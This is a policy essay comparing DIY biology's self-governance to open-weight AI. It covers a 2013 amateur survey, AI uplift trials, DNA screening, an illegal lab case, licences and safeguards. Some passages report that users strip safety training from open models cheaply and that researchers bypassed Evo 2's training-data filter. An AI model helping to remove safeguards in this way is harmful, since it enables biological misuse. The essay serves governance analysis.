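The best evidence on the number of DIY biologists is a survey that Grushkin and colleagues ran for the Wilson Center between January and March 2013. They advertised it on DIYbio.org's message board, through community leaders, and on the forums of community labs and hackerspaces (shared workshops for hobbyists). They received 359 replies, 82 per cent of them from the United States, and estimated that there were 3,000 to 4,000 DIY biologists in all. A third of the active participants had joined in the second half of 2012.

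The respondents were well educated, with about 19 per cent holding a doctorate (including medical and law degrees) and another 27 per cent a master's. Of the 305 respondents included in the workplace figures, 46 per cent used a community lab, 35 per cent a hackerspace, 28 per cent a university, company or government lab, and 26 per cent their homes, with many using more than one. Only 23 people, or 8 per cent, worked exclusively at home. Grushkin and colleagues conclude that the other 92 per cent worked in group spaces, where someone would notice reckless or sinister behaviour.

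That conclusion needs some care, because the group spaces include conventional laboratories with their own safety offices. The detailed breakdown lists one person who worked exclusively in a conventional lab, but the totals add up only if there were 32. So a fair number of these "amateurs" did all their reported work in places that already had professional oversight, and the 92 per cent is a poor measure of how many people the community's own rules reached.

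The experiments were modest. About 45 per cent of respondents had added a gene to bacteria in the previous two years and 13 per cent had synthesised one. Grushkin and colleagues compare this to a computer club in which fewer than half the members have installed a program and few have written one. Twelve of the 210 people who answered the question on safety levels had worked at biosafety level 2, mostly with human cell lines, and one respondent claimed to work with pit vipers.

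People chose whether to answer the survey, so the 8 per cent is probably too low. Someone who worked alone and avoided the forums was less likely to see it, and someone planning harm had good reason to ignore it. The survey's designers also weren't neutral, since Grushkin came from Genspace and Bobe of DIYbio.org helped with the questions. Grushkin and colleagues admit that nobody can know what every member of a decentralised movement is doing.

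Still, the survey is decent evidence about the typical amateur of 2013, and it suggests that most of them could not have caused great harm. Grushkin and colleagues advised policymakers to look no more than five to seven years ahead when discussing the risks, so this reassurance extends only to 2020 at the latest. They wanted officials and amateurs to agree in advance on benchmarks for when oversight should change. Amateurs were more open to this than their reputation suggests. Although 75 per cent opposed extra government oversight at the time, 43 per cent thought there should be some in future.

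### Are the barriers falling?

By 2026 people who worried about DIY biology were arguing that the barriers of skill, equipment and supply had all weakened. They pointed out that community labs put novices next to professionals and run practical classes, which pass on the tacit knowledge that amateurs supposedly lack. Amateurs had also been cutting the cost of equipment for years. In 2013 they could build a DNA-copying machine from a $600 kit, when a professional one cost more than $2,000, and consumer 3D printers have since made other laboratory parts cheaper.

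This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the sceptics' 2014 case as permanent. But cheaper equipment and better classes only explain how a patient person could become a competent biologist over several years alongside other people, not how an isolated beginner could do it quickly. Artificial intelligence might change that, because a chatbot can offer expert advice at any hour to someone no mentor would take on.

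By early 2025, AI models outperformed experts on written questions. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to an article written for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Novices can use this knowledge in computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026).

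*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest public randomised trial of whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped lab. They got safety training but no technical instruction, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Their five tasks modelled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

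Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Most of the models dated from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end of the study. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

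Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five people without it (6.6 per cent). AI did seem to help along the way, since the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In that group, 69 per cent learned to grow human cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. That makes sense if beginners lack hands-on knowledge, because a video can show them how an expert performs a technique.

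The result is less reassuring than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The industry-backed Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design, and Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance.

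The study gives some support to both sceptics about tacit knowledge and believers in it. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, a skill that Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder for them. Five of 76 novices completed the whole core sequence in eight weeks without AI. But the novices worked in a lab that others had built, stocked and paid for. Hong and colleagues had also simplified some of the tasks, and no participant had to combine them into a single project.

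Much stronger models have come out since the trial, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their figures as a worst case. The models in the trial often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, a fault that better models could correct even if users gained no manual skill. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still judge that AI mainly helps with digital tasks. But they also cite a later analysis which argues that people have overstated the tacit-knowledge barrier, and that current models can guide a user accurately through a hazardous procedure. They also describe AI systems that have directed laboratory robots to grow cells and assemble DNA. Such robots remove the need for manual skill, at least for people who have access to them.

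Most amateurs in 2013 probably could not have done great harm, but this has become less certain every year since. The trial is some evidence that beginners still could not have done so in mid-2025.

### Control over DNA orders

Even a skilled person needs materials, and companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point between a design on a computer and a physical organism. Checks on orders apply even to people who have never heard of DIYbio, whom a code of ethics would not reach.

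Screening at this control point has little legal backing. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework would have made screening a condition of federal research funding from spring 2025. In May 2025, an executive order paused the framework and called for a revised version within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory. Much of the screening that companies have done has therefore also been self-governance, although this kind can stop a delivery.

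### The Las Vegas house

A suspected laboratory at a house in east Las Vegas briefly seemed to match the warnings about garage bioterrorism in early 2026. Police and the FBI searched the house on 31 January and 1 February and removed refrigerators' worth of vials and equipment. TribLive reported that, according to the sheriff, the owner was already facing trial over an unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California. A lawyer for the man, Jia Bei Zhu, also known as David He, said Zhu had been in federal custody for three years and had no involvement in any laboratory at the house.

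The FBI said in KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab* that most of the items found in the house were consistent with parts for medical test kits. The search also turned up some old virus samples, but sequencing showed that the viruses were neither new nor engineered, and the bureau saw no sign of a continuing threat to the public. Investigators thought the material might be left over from Zhu's California business or from his abandoned plan to open a medical laboratory in Las Vegas. According to slides from the Nevada Office of Emergency Management, the material came from California and reached the house in late 2023.

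Some uncertainty remains about what the samples were and whether the laboratory was in use. According to the Nevada slides, the FBI had tested 15 of the 1,266 samples, with more tests to come. In *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*, Howell (2026) reports that many samples had degraded too far for the FBI to be sure what they were. Howell also writes that Zhu was apparently able to keep the laboratory running from custody, but the FBI and Nevada accounts describe something closer to a badly kept storeroom than a working laboratory.

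In May 2026 a jury found Zhu guilty on all 12 counts of fraud, according to the Mid Valley Times' *Reedley biolab operator found guilty on 12 counts of fraud* (2026). He had sold more than a million COVID tests for nearly $4 million, KTNV reported. In late October the court postponed his sentencing again, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

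None of these accounts links Zhu or the house to DIYbio, and a commercial fraud is a poor example of garage bioterrorism. The case better illustrates who voluntary norms fail to reach. The Reedley site held at least 20 infectious agents, by Howell's account, and its owner would not have asked a community lab's safety committee for advice. Local officials found the Reedley laboratory by chance, and investigated the Las Vegas house after visitors said they had fallen ill. There is no sign that anyone around Zhu belonged to the FBI's neighbourhood watch. Howell argues that the government should extend its oversight to privately funded work with pathogens, because nobody knows how many such places exist.

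## Whether the precedent fits open AI

Few authors have argued that DIYbio or iGEM is, or is not, a good model for open AI. The nearest arguments draw on other parts of biotechnology's history. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, use lessons from biotechnology to show the limits of the Asilomar AI principles, a set of voluntary guidelines from the Future of Life Institute. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, treats early biotechnology, nuclear weapons and polygraph testing as precedents for AI, and concludes that "self-policing by technical experts is never enough". The essay *diy biology a risk in the making* argues in the other direction, using computing and 3D-printed guns to predict where amateur biology is heading. Because there is no established debate to report, this section makes the comparison between DIYbio and open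 AI itself.

### What the two communities share

The people involved in DIY biology and open AI are fairly similar. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects. The developers' motives included widening access to AI, promoting open science and supporting neglected languages. Amateur biologists would recognise most of these motives. Open AI also has large volunteer efforts by skilled people, such as the BigScience Workshop, in which more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries built the language model BLOOM.

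Some users of open models also dislike regulation enough to look for ways around it. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that some members of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about open models, saw releasing weights as a way to make regulation unworkable, because "enforcement becomes pointless" once models are in circulation. Amateur biologists who disliked the rules could keep quiet about a home lab, but they had no comparable way to make the rules unenforceable for everyone.

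Codes of ethics and friendly officials would plausibly appeal to many people in open AI, as they did in DIYbio. But those arrangements also depended on the physical conditions of laboratory work, which are very different from those of open AI.

### Where they differ

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the economist Elinor Ostrom's work to AI. Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had governed successfully for a long time, sometimes for centuries. These systems tended to have clear rules about who belonged, monitors who were members or answered to them, and penalties that grew with the seriousness of the offence. A community lab has at least the beginnings of these features, since members can see what happens at the next bench and the lab can exclude members.

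Garrido-Merchán thinks communities can govern AI resources in this way too, and a project like BigScience might manage it. Governing people who only download a model is harder. Linåker and colleagues cite research on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, which found that "nomadic" users crowd around a new model and soon move on to the next. Many never need to speak to anyone. Someone running a model on a home computer usually works alone, whereas most amateur biologists worked around other people, even if the 2013 survey understated how many worked only at home.

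A biologist also has to keep getting reagents, DNA and often bench space from other people, any of whom can refuse. Someone who has downloaded a model needs only a computer to run it. The largest models need hardware that few people own, so companies that rent out computing power keep some control over their use. But Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free tools now run compressed models on consumer machines, where cloud providers can't see them.

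The biology precedent fits AI-assisted biology better than AI-assisted hacking, because a cyberattack has no physical step that a supplier can refuse to carry out. A person who designs a dangerous protein still has to get it made, and a DNA company can refuse the order whether the design came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

Open-weight models are also harder to withdraw than most amateur biology projects. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says they come with "no undo button", since anyone can copy and redistribute the weights indefinitely. Work in biology can be hard to undo too. An organism that spreads in the wild can multiply without human help, which a file can't do, and RaDVaC's vaccine instructions stayed online after the group parted ways with Just One Giant Lab. But most amateur projects involved harmless organisms that their owners could destroy.

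Printed guns may be a closer match for this part of the problem. *diy biology a risk in the making* describes the FGC-9, a gun made entirely from unregulated parts, whose pseudonymous designer released it in 2020. Authorities have since recovered copies in more than 12 countries. The number of untraceable guns recovered in California rose from 26 in 2015 to more than 11,000 a year, and years later, in 2026, the state sued websites that distribute gun blueprints.

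Finally, open AI is far bigger than DIY biology. Linåker and colleagues put the number of practitioners in the millions and the number of models on Hugging Face at almost two million. DIYbio.org's early network had about 2,000 people.

### A worked example on numbers

How much can a clean record among 2,000 people show about a group of millions? The following figures are purely illustrative.

Suppose 2,000 amateur biologists worked for ten years, or 20,000 person-years, without one case of serious misuse. If the chance of serious misuse in any person-year is p, the chance of no cases in n person-years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as an approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the rate when no cases have been observed, and call it the rule of three. Here the bound is 3/20,000, or 1.5 cases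 a year per 10,000 people.

Now suppose that open models have ten million users. The same rate would mean 1,500 cases of serious misuse every year.

This shows only that DIYbio's record is too small to exclude a rate that would be disastrous in a much larger group. It is not a forecast, and the true rate among amateurs may have been zero. Assuming 4,000 amateurs instead of 2,000, the top of the 2013 estimate, lowers the bound to 750 cases a year. Excluding more than one case a year among ten million people would require 30 million person-years without an incident, which 2,000 amateurs would need 15,000 years to accumulate.

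The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed every serious case, that the number of amateurs stayed constant, and that one person's misuse doesn't make another's more likely. The last assumption is more plausible for people working at separate benches than for open AI, where one person can remove the safeguards from a model and republish it for thousands of others.

The comparison also assumes that amateur biologists and people who download open models are alike in their intentions, their abilities and the power of their tools. This is its most doubtful assumption, and it could be wrong in either direction. People who join a public mailing list about biology are probably less likely to mean harm than people who download a model anonymously, but most downloaders presumably want help with routine tasks like coding or paperwork. And if amateur biologists caused no harm because they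 lacked the skill, as seems likely for many of them, their record is little evidence of what people would do with more capable tools.

Open AI's own record could be much more informative. If ten million people used open models for a year without serious misuse, the rule of three would put the upper bound at three cases a year. But nobody can count the cases, because developers can't see what users do with their copies. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. Their warning goes slightly too far, because a few years without such misuse among millions of users are some evidence about the models of those years. They are weak evidence about stronger models, which was the warning's main point.

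### Codes and licences

The nearest AI counterpart to the 2011 codes is a set of community commitments on AI protein design from 2024. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* reports that more than 170 scientists who lead research teams signed them. Signatories agree to report worrying research and to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. According to GeekWire, the statement also asks researchers to review the safety and security of new models before releasing them. The signatories generally favour open access, but The Decoder reports that they accept restrictions on AI systems with unresolved risks. These commitments are much more specific than "adopt safe practices". *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) followed them with recommended actions for scientists, policy practitioners and funders.

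Documented precautions are still rare in the wider field. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 2.5 per cent had a documented risk assessment before release, and 3.2 per cent had any documented safeguards. Among the leading general-purpose language models, 95 per cent had safeguards, compared with 1.4 per cent of the other models.

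Epoch AI did not track who had signed, so these figures don't show that signatories broke their promises. Many of the models are also harmless, and a developer may have checked for risks without writing it up. Still, if most developers had adopted the norm, there would probably be more evidence of it. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 57 leading biological tools, in which 61.5 per cent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. It found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was. Most of those tools probably predate the commitments, so the analysis can't test the new norms, but it provides a baseline for judging them.

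Developers of general-purpose models rely more on licences and acceptable-use policies, which list what users must not do. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, the page that describes a model, and 85 per cent had an explicit licence, but only 21.2 per cent referred to an acceptable-use policy. A model's popularity had no meaningful connection with how thoroughly its card covered governance.

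Ordinary open-source licences make the problem worse. The standard definition of open source forbids discrimination against any field of use, so a licence that meets it can't ban weapons work. Even a licence with the DIYbio codes' clause on peaceful purposes wouldn't meet the definition. About 61 per cent of the 500 models used permissive licences, which grant broad rights to use and change the model. Alibaba published a usage policy for its popular Qwen models, but the models' cards and licences don't mention it.

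Some developers have written licences that restrict use, as BigScience did for BLOOM and Meta does for Llama. These licences have a better legal footing, but Chae and colleagues doubt that they can be enforced, because developers have few ways to detect a breach. American courts have also been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used even though the licence prohibited it.

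The AI licences look more binding than the 2011 codes but have much the same weakness, since anyone who breaks a licence's terms already has the model.

### Governments and developers

Anyone running an AI version of the FBI's outreach would have to decide whom to build relationships with. Users are too numerous and scattered for a neighbourhood watch, and their neighbours mostly can't see what they are doing. Developers are a better prospect. Linåker and colleagues cite research showing that 1 per cent of models on Hugging Face account for 99 per cent of downloads. That is still some 20,000 models, but many come from the same few companies.

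The EU has tried something like this with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act published in July 2025. Özcan and colleagues report that the code encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users, because models are hard to monitor after release. Mistral, a French developer of open models, had reportedly committed to the code. Özcan and colleagues also hope that contact between developers and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute will lead to common standards.

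A 2024 US federal report, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew. This approach resembles the oversight benchmarks that Grushkin and colleagues proposed for DIYbio.

Good relations with most developers may not be enough, though. One group's refusal to cooperate did not cancel the others' caution in DIYbio, but it can in open AI, where one company may publish, after minimal evaluation, the equivalent of a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Özcan and colleagues also note that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework.

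### Conditions on release

iGEM can set conditions because teams want a place in the competition. Hosts, funders and publishers have something similar to offer in open AI, but they have made less use of it.

Hugging Face could refuse to host a model or take one down, and the developer would lose access to its large audience. It describes part of its approach as self-governance, using the word in the title of a 2024 post on user reports that *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025) cites. But according to Chae and colleagues, the sections on risks and limitations in Hugging Face's standard model card are optional. Taking down a model also doesn't remove copies people have already made.

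Funders can act earlier. The French government gave BigScience, a volunteer project, subsidised time on a supercomputer, and the project would have struggled to train BLOOM without it. A funder could require a risk assessment in return, as Just One Giant Lab required grant applicants to accept its biosafety guidelines, but this would not affect companies that pay for their own computers.

Some researchers have to state, when they write up a model, whether the release of a high-risk model includes safeguards. In the checklist in *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), the researchers answered that the question did not apply, because their model analyses cells and does not design biological sequences. That seems fair, but they were judging their own work. iGEM has professional reviewers read its forms, and even they missed the gene drive in 2016.

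### Safeguards after release and before it

Developers usually train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo that training in an open model. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that people have altered "numerous" open models to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks, without giving a count. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's larger models for under $200 of computing. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it, and that standard tests often miss the change. Such accidents are closer to a biosafety problem than a biosecurity one.

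Because of this, some developers leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. The makers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data. The update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites evidence that such filtering holds up better than other safeguards, but calls the methods for open models immature. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers bypassed Evo 2's filter and gave the model a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. The precautions are also up to the developer. Scientific American describes the precautions taken with an open-source model that designed new bacteria-killing viruses as welcome but "largely voluntary".

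Filtering is nonetheless a useful form of self-governance in open AI, because the developer does it while still holding the only copy of the model. It is also harder to get around than a licence, which a user can ignore, because restoring the missing knowledge takes some work. But one developer's filtering does not bind its competitors, and Epoch AI found filtering in only about a third of the few biology-specific models that had any safeguards.

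### The defence of open weights

Defenders of open weights can accept most of these differences and still oppose restrictions. Gomes argues that closing off open models would leave a few companies and countries in control of advanced AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 per cent. Most countries can't train a leading model, but they can download one and adapt it to their own languages and institutions. If they had to rent access instead, they would depend on foreign companies and often have to send them their data.

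Gomes also doubts that restrictions would stop misuse. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong open model in January 2025 despite American limits on the chips it could buy. Customers can also remove the safeguards from some closed models that the provider lets them adapt. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* accepts this last point but notes that removing safeguards is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. The provider of a closed model can fix the weakness or close the customer's account.

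The argument that restriction drives people underground is familiar from DIYbio, and the evidence for it in AI is also indirect. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. That shows office workers ignore bans on convenient software, but not what a would-be attacker would do if the best open models disappeared. Gomes's other example, a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, is better evidence that determined buyers get round controls, although the authorities caught the smugglers.

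Open models also help defenders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits them with distributing power, reducing single points of failure and making safety research easier. Researchers can examine an open model's inner workings without the developer's permission and keep studying it if the developer loses interest. A small hospital or government office can run one on its own machines to look for weaknesses in its systems without showing them to an outside company. Restrictions would take these uses away from law-abiding people first, while anyone with an old copy could keep using it.

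That is a good argument against a blanket ban but a weaker one against checks before release. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety, which would leave most models freely available. In *AI and biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) want governments to evaluate advanced biological models and impose safety measures only if needed. Under either proposal, researchers could still study the many models that pass.

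Gomes would rather keep the weights open and put the controls in hardware, using chips that can verify what kind of work they are doing and limit large unauthorised jobs. This would give open AI a control that still works after the weights are released, which it mostly lacks now. Replacing existing chips would take years, and Gomes acknowledges that the scheme raises civil liberties questions. It would also build monitoring into the equipment instead of asking people to watch one another, as the FBI did with amateur biologists.
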